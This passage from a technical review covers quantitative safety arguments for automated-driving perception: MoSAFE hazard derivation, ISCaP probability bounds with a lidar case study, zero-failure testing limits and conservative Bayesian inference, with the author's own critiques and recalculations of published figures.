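The worst moment comes late in the approach. Suppose the interruption begins when the car has slowed to *v* m/s. The stopped car is then *v*²/2 + 5 metres ahead, and after *τ* seconds of acceleration the car is travelling at *v* + *τ*. Even full braking fails to prevent contact if *τ* is at least

(4/3)√(*v*² + 5) − *v*.

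The shortest interruption that can cause a hazard lasts 1.97 seconds and begins when the car is travelling at about 2.5 m/s and the stopped car is about 8 metres away. An interruption that began at the start of the approach would have to last 6.9 seconds.

The last step at this level is to convert impact speeds into the severity classes of ISO 26262, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), using crash statistics for belted front-seat occupants:

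| Severity | Impact speed (m/s) | Total interruption that can cause it (s) |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 to 5.3 | 1.97 to 2.29 |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 | 2.29 to 2.76 |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 | 2.76 to 3.57 |
| S3 | 10.3 to 15 | 3.57 to 7.83 |

The speed limits are conservative because they equate the impact speed with the occupants' change in speed. If the two cars weigh the same, that change is about half the impact speed. The 3.57-second limit, however, seems slightly too high. On the planned braking curve, a car travelling at 6.93 m/s is 29 metres from the stopped car. If it then accelerates at 1 m/s², it hits the stopped car after 3.37 seconds, at 10.3 m/s. The same calculation reproduces the limits of 2.29 and 2.76 seconds.

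The approach lasts at most 150 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Rounding 1.97 seconds down to whole steps gives 19, so an approach with fewer than 19 interrupted steps cannot end in a collision. Czarnecki and Kuwajima call 19 or more interrupted steps out of 150 a hazardous behaviour pattern.

### Working backwards to the detector

The next task is to find the errors that could produce this pattern. MoSAFE works backwards through the software one component at a time, looking for every input sequence that would make the component produce the dangerous output. Computer scientists call the condition that describes all these sequences a weakest precondition.

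The driving policy is easy to analyze. When it receives no obstacle, it treats the road as clear, which counts as an interruption. An error sequence is therefore hazardous if the stopped car is missing from the policy's input in 19 or more of the 150 steps.

That input comes from a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame and keeps an object alive through short gaps. In the system that Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested, the tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. The exact set of dangerous detector sequences is awkward to write down, because it depends on how the misses are grouped. They replace it with a larger, simpler set. This tracker can hide misses but never adds any, so 19 missing steps at its output require at least 19 misses by the detector. Hence

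P(collision caused by misses) ≤ P(at least 19 misses in 150 frames).

Replacing the exact set with a larger one is called conservative over-approximation. The larger set must contain every dangerous sequence, or the inequality fails. It may also contain harmless ones, which make the requirement stricter than necessary. For example, 19 single misses spread evenly over the approach match the pattern, although the tracker would bridge every gap and the car would brake normally. So do 19 misses in a row at the start, although the car would have ample time to recover.

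The over-approximation can be large. Suppose a detector misses 10% of frames independently. It will miss at least 19 of 150 frames in about one approach in six, far too often to meet the requirement. Yet the tracker drops the car only after at least nine consecutive misses, which occur in about one approach in eight million. The pattern also gives a miss at 110 metres the same weight as one at 8 metres, although detectors usually miss distant cars more often. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) over-approximates even further by counting any single miss within a region of interest as hazardous, although a crash in its version of the stopped-car scenario takes 14 consecutive misses.

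Engineers can tighten the pattern, but a tighter pattern may leave out dangerous sequences. For example, limiting only runs of 20 or more consecutive misses at the tracker's output, because 1.97 seconds is just under 20 frames, would overlook the combined effect of shorter runs. An interruption of 1.9 seconds can leave the car needing to brake at 2 m/s², and a second interruption of 1.5 seconds is then enough to cause contact, although neither run reaches 20 frames. Simply counting misses avoids this mistake.

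MoSAFE traces a hazard back only as far as the detector's errors, because nobody can work backwards through a neural network to describe all the images that would make it miss a car. Engineers instead test the detector in each condition to estimate how often the hazardous pattern of misses occurs. They do not need to know what triggers the misses, as long as the tests cover the conditions in the right proportions.

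### The check in simulation

Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared these predictions with the behaviour of real driving software, WISE-ADS, in a detailed simulator. They first adjusted the model to match the software's acceleration, braking and reaction times. The adjusted model predicted that seven misses would be safe if the tracker had not yet found the stopped car, and 16 if it had.

They then deleted the stopped car from 23 to 27 consecutive frames of the detector's output, at the worst moment according to the model, and ran each case 100 times. With 23 missing frames there were no collisions. With 24, the car crashed in 17% of runs, and with 27 it crashed in all of them. The model was conservative mainly because its calculations had the car accelerating as hard as possible during the interruption, whereas the simulated car accelerated more gently.

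On this evidence, they propose to limit the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames, the length of a normal stop for this car. The model guarantees safety only up to 16 misses, so the argument for allowing 17 to 23 depends on the simulation. No collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The simulation also tested only the moment identified using the model, so it would not have revealed a worse one. A limit on the probability of 17 or more misses would be harder for the detector to meet but easier to justify.

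The model made the check practical. All 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, whereas a search through random sequences of misses would have taken far longer.

### Errors other than misses

Wrong measurements matter less than misses in this scenario. If the car always brakes 14% less than it should, it overshoots by less than 2.5 centimetres, because the policy keeps recalculating and brakes harder as the distance shrinks. Even with half the required braking, it overshoots by less than 2 metres, well within the 5-metre gap. Because the required braking depends on the square of the speed, the car would brake this weakly if it underestimated its own speed by about 7% in the first case and 29% in the second. But if such errors can occur together with misses, engineers must recalculate the interruption limits with the weaker braking included.

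False detections are also dangerous mainly when they persist. In one recording, Kaul and colleagues found a non-existent car that stayed in the output for 39 frames, or 19 seconds. Responding to it would never have required braking above 1.6 m/s², but doing so throughout would have slowed the vehicle by 7.2 m/s. The danger also depends on the traffic behind. Oboril and colleagues calculate that at 130 km/h, one second of unnecessary emergency braking causes a severe collision only if the next car is less than 20 metres behind.

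### When the vehicle changes

The limit of 19 steps belongs to one combination of policy, brakes and tracker. Repeating the calculation with one value changed at a time gives:

| Change | Shortest interruption that can cause contact (s) | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.97 | 19 |
| Full braking of 4 m/s² instead of 8, as on a wet road | 1.73 | 17 |
| Acceleration of 2 m/s² instead of 1 when the road seems clear | 1.53 | 15 |
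| Planned braking of 2 m/s² instead of 1 | 1.49 | 14 |
| Planned gap of 2 metres instead of 5 | 1.25 | 12 |

Halving the braking power reduces the limit less than shortening the gap does. A software update that made the car stop closer to the traffic ahead could therefore invalidate the detector's safety requirement without any change to the detector. In an earlier case study by Salay and colleagues, the car accelerated at 3 m/s² and the shortest dangerous interruption was only 0.48 seconds.

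Lowering the car's top speed would not change the 1.97-second limit, because the worst moment comes when the car has already slowed to about 2.5 m/s. But a top speed of 10 m/s would rule out S3 crashes in this scenario, since they require an impact above 10.3 m/s.

Changes to the tracker are harder to judge. If it dropped objects after three misses instead of nine, the limit of 19 detector misses would still hold, because the derivation did not rely on the tracker to bridge gaps. The simulation's limit of 24 would not hold, because it includes the nine frames that the tracker bridged. Even the limit of 19 fails if the new tracker can add misses of its own. Suppose the tracker drops an object at the first miss and needs three detections in a row to restore it. A detector that misses every third frame would then keep the stopped car out of the tracker's output, and seven misses would remove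 it for 21 frames.

The derivation also requires outputs that engineers can interpret. Some newer driving systems pass internal numerical codes between neural networks instead of lists of objects, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that MoSAFE does not work for such systems. For these systems, engineers would have to inject disturbances into the complete system and search for crashes in simulation. They can find dangerous sequences this way, but without any guarantee that they have found them all.

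## Adding up the hazard probability across conditions

Nineteen misses in 150 frames can cause a collision, so engineers have to find out how often an approach will contain that many. This depends on how often the vehicle meets a stopped car, how often each kind of weather, light or traffic occurs, and how many frames the detector misses in each. Salay and colleagues combine these quantities in ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), a template for safety arguments, to get an upper bound on the probability of a crash caused by perception errors.

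### A sum over hazards

ISCaP divides driving into states, one per frame, so a vehicle that processes ten frames a second passes through 36,000 states an hour. The goal is to bound the probability that a randomly chosen state is a crash caused by perception errors. The template assumes that every other part of the vehicle works as designed. If engineers expect the camera itself to fail at some rate, they have to add the probability of the resulting crashes.

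Nobody can test this probability directly, so engineers divide it by hazard. One hazard might be hitting a stopped car, and another turning left in front of an oncoming car that the detector has placed too far away. For each hazard, they multiply three factors:

- *E*, the exposure, is the probability that a state completes the scenario, such as one approach to a stopped car.
- *M* is the probability that the hazardous error pattern occurs during the scenario.
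- *C* is the probability of a crash, given the scenario and the pattern.

The product *E* × *M* × *C* is exact by the chain rule of probability, but it covers only crashes in which the pattern occurred. As in MoSAFE, the pattern must therefore contain every dangerous sequence of errors.

Adding up the hazards gives

P(crash caused by misperception) ≤ *R* + Σ *E*ᵢ*M*ᵢ*C*ᵢ,

where the residual *R* covers hazards that nobody has identified. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) estimates the risk of a whole vehicle in a similar way, by multiplying exposure, crash probability and the consequences of the crash, then integrating over all scenarios in the ODD. ISCaP has no factor for consequences. Engineers who need to distinguish light injuries from deaths repeat the calculation for each severity class, with a different error pattern where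 necessary.

Salay and colleagues define the hazards so that no drive belongs to more than one, which makes the total a risk budget like BMW's. If the hazards overlapped, the sum would still be a valid upper bound, because counting a crash twice only raises it.

The residual, *R*, is the hardest term to justify. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a list of pre-crash scenarios by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The other 0.6% could then be the basis for *R*. Because 0.6% is a share of crashes, engineers must multiply it by a crash rate before adding it to the other terms. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison, 0.6% is about 0.02 per million miles. This would be a reasonable residual for a machine that made the same mistakes as people. But machines can also make errors that hardly appear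 in human crash records, such as mistaking the moon for a traffic light, so the true residual could be much larger.

### Perception-only conditions

Retraining the detector changes *M* but normally leaves the exposure alone. *M* also varies with the conditions. Salay and colleagues call a condition "perception-only" if it affects how often the detector errs without restricting how the vehicle drives. Examples are the lighting and the colour of the stopped car. If the conditions do not overlap and together cover every case, then

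*M* = Σ *s*ⱼ*m*ⱼ,

where *s*ⱼ is the share of scenarios in which condition *j* holds and *m*ⱼ is the probability of the error pattern in that condition. A checklist such as CV-HAZOP can suggest the conditions, while weather records and vehicle sales statistics can supply some of the shares. A "nominal" condition collects all the cases that remain. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that it may contain difficult cases that nobody has separated out, and they propose to split it in future work.

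Each share must be measured within the scenario, because it may differ from the share of all driving. Suppose it rains during 5% of driving but during 60% of approaches on slippery roads. For a hazard that arises on slippery roads, engineers who used 5% would understate the contribution of rain by a factor of 12. Lighting probably depends little on whether the vehicle is at an intersection, so one figure for lighting can serve for several scenarios. ISO 21448 gives little guidance on these shares. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* points out that the standard treats the occurrence of a triggering condition as part of the overall risk but does not define it.

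### The lidar case

Salay and colleagues analyzed one hazard, a stopped car ahead, for a lidar detector called PointPillars. The ODD is that of the KITTI dataset, which represents clear summer days in a small city.

The vehicle in this example travels at up to 40 km/h, brakes at 2.01 m/s² in normal driving and at 2.86 m/s² in an emergency, and should stop 4 metres short of the stopped car. The shortest dangerous interruption of braking is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. The tracker loses a car only after nine consecutive misses, so Salay and colleagues define the hazardous error pattern as 14 or more misses, consecutive or not. The longest approach lasts 55 frames.

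For the exposure *E*, they assume that the vehicle meets a stopped car at every intersection and that intersections are 500 metres apart. The vehicle covers 1.11 metres per frame, so *E* is 1.11/500, or about 0.0022. They set *C* to 1, which is cautious because the pattern, like MoSAFE's, also contains harmless sequences.

They chose one condition to separate from the nominal case, a crowded scene, with more than ten objects within 40 metres. If the detector misses the car in each frame with probability *p*, and misses in different frames are independent, the probability of the pattern is at most

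*m* = Σ (55 choose *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 14 to 55.

To estimate *p*, Salay and colleagues took KITTI frames with a car directly ahead and counted those in which the detector missed it. They ignored every other error, such as a missed cyclist on the pavement, because it would not cause this crash. (Definition 9 in the preprint, which defines this measure, has "not in" where it needs "in" to count errors. Taken literally, it gives a nominal miss rate of 0.948 instead of 0.052.) The frames include moving cars as well as stopped ones, but they consider this harmless for a test of single frames. If many of the cars were further away than the 35 metres at which this approach begins, the measured rate is probably too high for the scenario.

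They then added an allowance for sampling error, 2.58 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*) for *N* frames, which corresponds to a 99% confidence interval. The results were:

| | Nominal | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Allowance for sampling error | 0.015 | 0.065 |
| Upper bound on miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Upper bound on pattern probability, *m* | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
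| Upper bound on share of scenes, *s* | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution, *s* × *m* | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

Crowded scenes made up 3.5% of the dataset, with an interval from 2.7% to 4.3%, so their share is at most 4.3% and the nominal share is at most 97.3%. The two shares add up to slightly more than 100% because both are upper bounds.

The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous approach in 10,000. Multiplying by the exposure of 0.0022 gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per state. At 36,000 states an hour, that is about 0.008 events per hour. At two approaches per kilometre, the rate is one event in roughly 5,000 km. The limit in the running example was only 10⁻⁷ per hour. The bound also covers only missed detections in one scenario, because Salay and colleagues left the residual as an unspecified variable.

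Confidence in the overall result is below 99% because the result depends on three intervals, one for each miss rate and one for the share of crowded scenes. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* gives the ISO 21448 rule for combining two estimates, which is to add their chances of error. With three 99% intervals, the combined confidence is at least 97%, provided each interval is accurate and the other assumptions hold.

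One of those assumptions is that the tracker is already following the stopped car when the approach begins. Otherwise it has no track to maintain, and the vehicle continues at full speed. At 40 km/h, the vehicle would cover the distance between the start of the approach and the last point for emergency braking in 1.18 seconds, so 12 misses in a row would be enough for a collision. Using 12 instead of 14 in the formula raises the bound almost ninefold, to 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ per approach. Engineers could keep the limit of 14 if they showed that the detector almost always finds a stopped car before the approach begins.

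### Why the crowded scenes dominate

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the bound, although they are rare and the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in them. They contribute so much because the sample contains only 67 crowded frames. The detector missed the car in 3 of them, but with so few frames, the true miss rate could be much higher. The formula then magnifies the difference. Raising *p* from 0.067 to 0.110, an increase of less than two thirds, makes 14 misses about 180 times as likely.

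If the measured rates were exactly right, crowded scenes would contribute less than 1% of the total, and the calculation would give one event in about 850,000 km instead of 5,000 km. The published bound therefore shows that 67 frames are too few to rule out that crowding makes this detector worse, but it is not evidence that crowding does.

Even this large allowance is too small, because its formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when a sample contains only three misses. An exact 99% binomial interval for 3 misses in 67 frames has an upper limit of 0.154 instead of 0.110. The bound on the pattern probability then rises from 0.002 to about 0.037, and the total rises 16-fold, to one event in about 310 km.

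The share of crowded scenes is also slightly too low. Salay and colleagues took it from the whole dataset, but the calculation should use the share among scenes with a car ahead. In the frames they used to test the detector, that share is 67 out of 1,546, or 4.3%, compared with 3.5% overall. Using the higher share, with its own allowance, would raise the published bound by about a quarter. The difference could be due to chance, but a car ahead is plausibly more common in busy traffic.

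### When misses come together

The binomial formula assumes that missing a car in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next frame more likely. Salay and colleagues consider this assumption appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it.

A few such cars would invalidate the bound. Suppose that for one stopped car in 1,000, the detector misses the car in every frame. This adds 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate per frame, well within the nominal allowance of 1.5 points, so the test would probably not reveal it. But one approach in 1,000 would then contain the hazardous pattern, ten times the published bound. The bound can hold only if fewer than one stopped car in 10,000 is missed in every frame, and a test on 1,546 frames cannot establish that.

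Weaker dependence also matters. In the following table, the detector's miss rate is fixed at 6.7% of frames, the nominal upper bound, while the chance that one miss is followed by another varies. The second column gives the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, assuming that each frame's outcome depends only on the previous frame's outcome.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Probability of the pattern |
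|---|---|
| 6.7% (independent) | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 7.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 90% | 0.097 |
| 100% (the detector misses a car always or never) | 0.067 |

If misses are fully dependent across frames, the probability of the pattern equals the single-frame miss rate. The total for nominal and crowded scenes is then about 0.07 per approach, or one event every 7 km. Nominal scenes would account for more than 90% of that, so the advice to concentrate on crowded scenes also depends on the independence assumption.

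A hazard is most probable when misses come in groups of exactly 14, the number needed to cause it. Under full dependence, a detector that misses a car does so in all 55 frames of the approach, and shorter groups would spread the same number of misses over more approaches. At a miss rate of 6.7%, an approach contains 3.7 misses on average, so if they always came in groups of exactly 14, about one approach in four would contain a group. This is the highest probability possible at that miss rate, and it is the only bound that holds without any assumption about dependence.

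Simulations support the view that the grouping of misses matters more than their number. In tests of a vehicle following another in traffic, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting the other vehicle more often raised the share of runs without a collision up to a detection rate of about 75%, but made no difference above that. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect.

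Counting every miss as dangerous is one way to avoid the independence assumption. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* did this when it applied ISCaP to a camera detector. It also replaced the hand-picked condition of crowding with ten groups of images that an algorithm learned from data, using weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and sharpness. It excluded from the ODD two groups in which the detector was unreliable, one of dark city streets on clear nights and the other of certain city streets on overcast days. For the remaining eight groups, the bound was 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per state, or about 18 events an hour, which is so high that it gives almost no information about the vehicle.

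A better solution is to measure how misses group together. Engineers can record complete approaches and count how many contain the pattern, although they would need a great many approaches to show that the probability is low. They can also fit a statistical model to the errors. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) builds such models from public driving data and uses them in a simulator in place of the sensors and the detector. A model that reproduced the length of the gaps in each condition could replace the binomial formula in ISCaP, but it could not reproduce the errors on a rare kind of car that was missing from the recordings.

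Engineers using ISCaP could also treat unusual appearance as a perception-only condition with its own formula, since Salay and colleagues already allow the formula to differ between conditions. Engineers could then assume that the detector misses an unusual car in every frame. The bound would then depend almost entirely on how common these cars are.

### Allocating a target

Engineers can use the calculation to estimate a bound from test results, as in the lidar case. They can also work backward from a tolerable hazard rate to the detector's allowable miss rate in each condition.

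Suppose the lidar detector has to meet the limit from the running example, 4 × 10⁻⁸ per approach. The published bound is about 2,500 times higher. If the engineers give each condition half of the allowance and keep the assumption of independence, the requirements are:

| | Nominal | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance per approach | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Permitted pattern probability | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
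| Permitted miss rate per frame | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |

The detector fails in both conditions, but for different reasons. In nominal scenes, the measured rate is above the permitted one, so testing more frames is unlikely to help and the engineers need a better detector. In crowded scenes, the measured rate is within the limit, and only the allowance for sampling error puts the bound over the limit. If the measured rate stayed at 4.5%, about 8,000 crowded frames would show that the detector meets the requirement, but more frames could also show that the true rate is higher.

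An equal split is arbitrary. The engineers could give nominal scenes nearly the whole allowance, but this would raise their permitted miss rate only from 3.9% to about 4.2%. Under the independence assumption, a small change in the miss rate has a very large effect on the pattern probability, so moving the allowance between conditions achieves little. If misses group together, the pattern probability is closer to proportional to the miss rate, and the split matters much more.

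Oboril and colleagues also work from the top down, for motorway driving. They weight each speed range by how often the vehicle drives in it and how often a dangerous situation arises there, and then derive one permitted perception error rate for all speeds. A single rate is reasonable only if misses are equally likely at every speed. They point out that this may not hold, because a faster vehicle needs to detect objects from further away, where the detector is more likely to miss them. Treating each distance range as a separate condition with its own miss rate would avoid the problem.

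### Data, a better detector or a smaller ODD

When a bound is too high, Czarnecki and Kuwajima list three remedies: improve the component, make the rest of the system less sensitive to its errors, or exclude the difficult conditions from the ODD. Collecting more data is a fourth, if the bound is high mainly because of a small sample. Recalculating the lidar case with one change at a time shows how much some of these would achieve:

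| Change | Bound per approach | One event in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,000 km |
| Test 1,479 crowded frames instead of 67, with the same measured rate | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 44,000 km |
| Exclude crowded scenes | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 43,000 km |
| Make 16 misses necessary for a hazard instead of 14 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 56,000 km |

Testing on more frames of crowded scenes and excluding those scenes have almost the same effect on the bound, so more testing is clearly preferable here. Exclusion would remove about 3.5% of the vehicle's operation, and drivers in the city probably want to use it in busy traffic. After either change, nearly all of the remaining bound comes from nominal scenes, so further work on crowding would barely lower it.

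Making the vehicle tolerate two more misses does slightly better, because it helps in both conditions. Engineers might do this by having the vehicle stop further from the car ahead or accelerate less when the road seems clear. This change is also less sensitive to the detector's weaknesses than the table suggests, because tolerating longer gaps in detection makes the vehicle safer even if misses come in short groups. It does not help with a car that the detector always misses.

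Under the binomial formula, improving the detector appears to be the most powerful remedy, because halving the upper bound on the nominal miss rate, from 6.7% to 3.35%, would cut the nominal pattern probability by a factor of more than 4,000. If misses were fully dependent, the same improvement would only halve that probability. Before paying for a better detector, engineers should therefore find out whether the current one's misses are scattered or concentrated on a few kinds of car. If they are concentrated, training examples of those cars would help more than a lower average miss rate.

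Engineers can reuse the same argument after retraining the detector. Salay and colleagues point out that the hazards, conditions and formulas stay the same, and that engineers can recalculate the bound by rerunning the detector on the same test frames. However, the exposure can change if they also alter the driving software so that the vehicle avoids busy roads where the detector performs poorly.

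Excluding a condition makes sense when the measured rate is clearly too high, the detector is unlikely to improve, and the vehicle does not need to operate in that condition. The vehicle must also be able to recognise the condition. This is difficult for crowding, because the vehicle would have to count the objects around it using the same detector. Crowded scenes in which the detector reported ten objects or fewer would still be included in the sum, probably with a higher miss rate than average.

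## Estimating error rates from tests

The lidar calculation required an upper bound on the detector's miss rate, and 67 crowded frames gave a poor one. A test can support a tighter bound when it contains more independent trials and when those trials more closely resemble real use. Safety targets require such low error rates that running enough trials is often impractical, so engineers look for other evidence to combine with the tests.

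### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a detector fails in each approach to a stopped car with an unknown probability *p*, and that approaches are independent. The chance of *n* approaches without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. About 3/*p* trials without a failure therefore support a rate below *p* at 95% confidence. The same rule holds for hourly rates, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 30 million failure-free hours. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

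Failures during the test do not rule out the claim, but they make it more expensive:

| Failures seen | Trials needed at 95% confidence | Hours needed for 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*p* | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*p* | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*p* | 63 million |
| 5 | 10.5/*p* | 105 million |
| 10 | 17.0/*p* | 170 million |

A 95% confidence level means that a detector whose true failure rate is above *p* would pass the test at most 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below *p*, which would also depend on what engineers knew beforehand. Even a detector that fails a third as often as the limit allows has only a 37% chance of completing 3/*p* trials without a failure.

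### Why testing alone falls short

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule to automated cars in *Driving to Safety*. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so showing that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

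Waymo's fleet has now driven about 271 million miles, so it is possible to drive such distances. But the fleet drove most of them after deployment and with many versions of the software. Developers who want the evidence before carrying passengers still face the problem of driving that far.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion for aircraft and trains, where requirements can be as strict as 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹² failures per hour. They showed that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees software run for *t* hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another *t* hours. Demonstrating a median time to failure of a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing.

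Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. A development method's good record helps little. If all ten products built with it have succeeded, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of success. Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system, almost twelve times as much testing raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. They concluded that combining different kinds of evidence improves confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

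Decomposition can reduce the testing much further because engineers can measure exposure separately. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) used recordings of German motorway traffic, and no automated driving, to estimate how often dangerous situations arise.

The reduction in testing depends on the assumptions used to combine the results for each part. Testing the limit of 4 × 10⁻⁸ failures per approach directly takes 75 million approaches. Under the binomial formula, a per-frame miss rate of about 4% was enough, which engineers can demonstrate with thousands of frames. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the independence assumption, which engineers cannot verify from those frames.

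### A sum over small cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the problem much more finely in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Their model estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels the next random input. It requires an operational profile (the probability distribution of inputs in use) and tests of how the classifier responds to small changes in an input.

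Their main example is a square containing points of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Divide the square into cells.** Each cell must be small enough that all its points have the same true label. The closest recorded points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues used cells 0.004 wide, 62,500 in all.
2. **Estimate how often each cell occurs.** They place a kernel on every recorded point and add the kernels up to get a smooth density. The density at the centre of cell *i*, multiplied by the cell's area, gives its probability, Op*ᵢ*.
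3. **Estimate the error probability in each cell.** They run the classifier on random points in the cell and count the answers that differ from the true label. The proportion of wrong answers is *λᵢ*. If recorded points in a cell have conflicting labels, they cautiously set *λᵢ* to 1.
4. **Add up the cells.** The overall error probability is *λ* = Σ Op*ᵢλᵢ*. The uncertainties in Op*ᵢ* and *λᵢ* combine into a variance for *λ*, which gives an upper bound.

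The sum has the same form as ISCaP's sum over perception-only conditions, with thousands of cells in place of two conditions. The results for three artificial datasets were:

| Dataset | Error on test points | Average over cells, equally weighted | Average weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

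In the main example, weighting by the profile raises the estimate because many inputs fall near the border between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

The weighted estimates are all below the error rate on test points, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data. If the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate directly estimates the same probability, so the weighted estimates may be too low, although Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the classifier is robust. A likely reason is that the model takes the classifier's own majority answer as the true label in cells with no recorded points, so a cell in which the classifier is always wrong counts as free of errors. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which is consistent with the larger gap. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong if the classifier performs very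 badly in some regions, which are the regions that matter most for the stopped car.

The published upper bounds also look too low. For the main example, the 97.5% bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. This bound equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. Unless the listed variances are standard deviations, the bound should be about 0.88%.

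### What happens with images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and splitting each into two intervals would give 2¹⁹⁶⁶⁰⁸ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the profile in that smaller space. They test only a random sample of small regions around recorded images, then average the results, weighted by the profile.

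Errors within a region can be very rare, so the method uses multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more likely ones. A one-in-a-million error might take six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. Each step could require a narrower margin between the classifier's score for the right label and its score for the next-best label. A few thousand samples per step can then replace many millions of random ones. Each region still took 6.7 seconds for a set of small photographs, compared with 0.04 seconds per cell in the main example.

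On handwritten digits, a few regions had most of the weight, so the upper bound was loose and the variance fluctuated as the sample grew. Training on deliberately altered images lowered the estimated error for both the digits and the photographs. On a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the same training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the component less reliable overall.

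The image version samples only regions around recorded images, so it gives no weight to conditions that nobody recorded. It also leaves out the uncertainty in the profile and in the test of each region. It estimates the probability of misclassification per image, which does not cover wrong positions, late detections, or how errors cluster over an approach.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a vehicle before its road tests. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one, and with little or no failure data, the details they invent can decide the result. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use two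 claims about the unknown failure probability *X*:

- with confidence *θ*, *X* is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*;
- *X* is certainly no lower than some very small value, because even perfect software cannot prevent a tyre from bursting.

Many prior distributions satisfy both claims. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence, after the test, that *X* is below the required limit *p*. If the test had no failures, this least favourable prior puts all its probability on two points. The share *θ* sits at *ε*, the worst value that still meets the goal. The remaining 1 − *θ* sits just above *p*. A system there breaks the limit, but by so little that failure-free driving takes as long as possible to expose it. After *n* miles without a failure, the confidence is

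*c* = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ],

and solving for the distance gives

*n* ≈ ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*).

Suppose a company wants 95% confidence that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. Its engineering goal is a rate 100 times lower. The distance it needs to drive without a death depends on its prior confidence in that goal:

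| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million thus corresponds to a prior confidence of about 50%. The last row shows how much of the final claim comes from the prior. A company that is 95% sure of beating human drivers a hundredfold is already 95% sure of at least matching them, without any test. These claims also give no basis for trusting any limit stricter than the goal, however far the cars drive.

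The argument therefore depends on the source of the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They also suggest using simulation and the record of similar systems. A learned detector offers much weaker grounds for confidence, so the method suits a vehicle with an independent safety subsystem better than it suits the detector alone.

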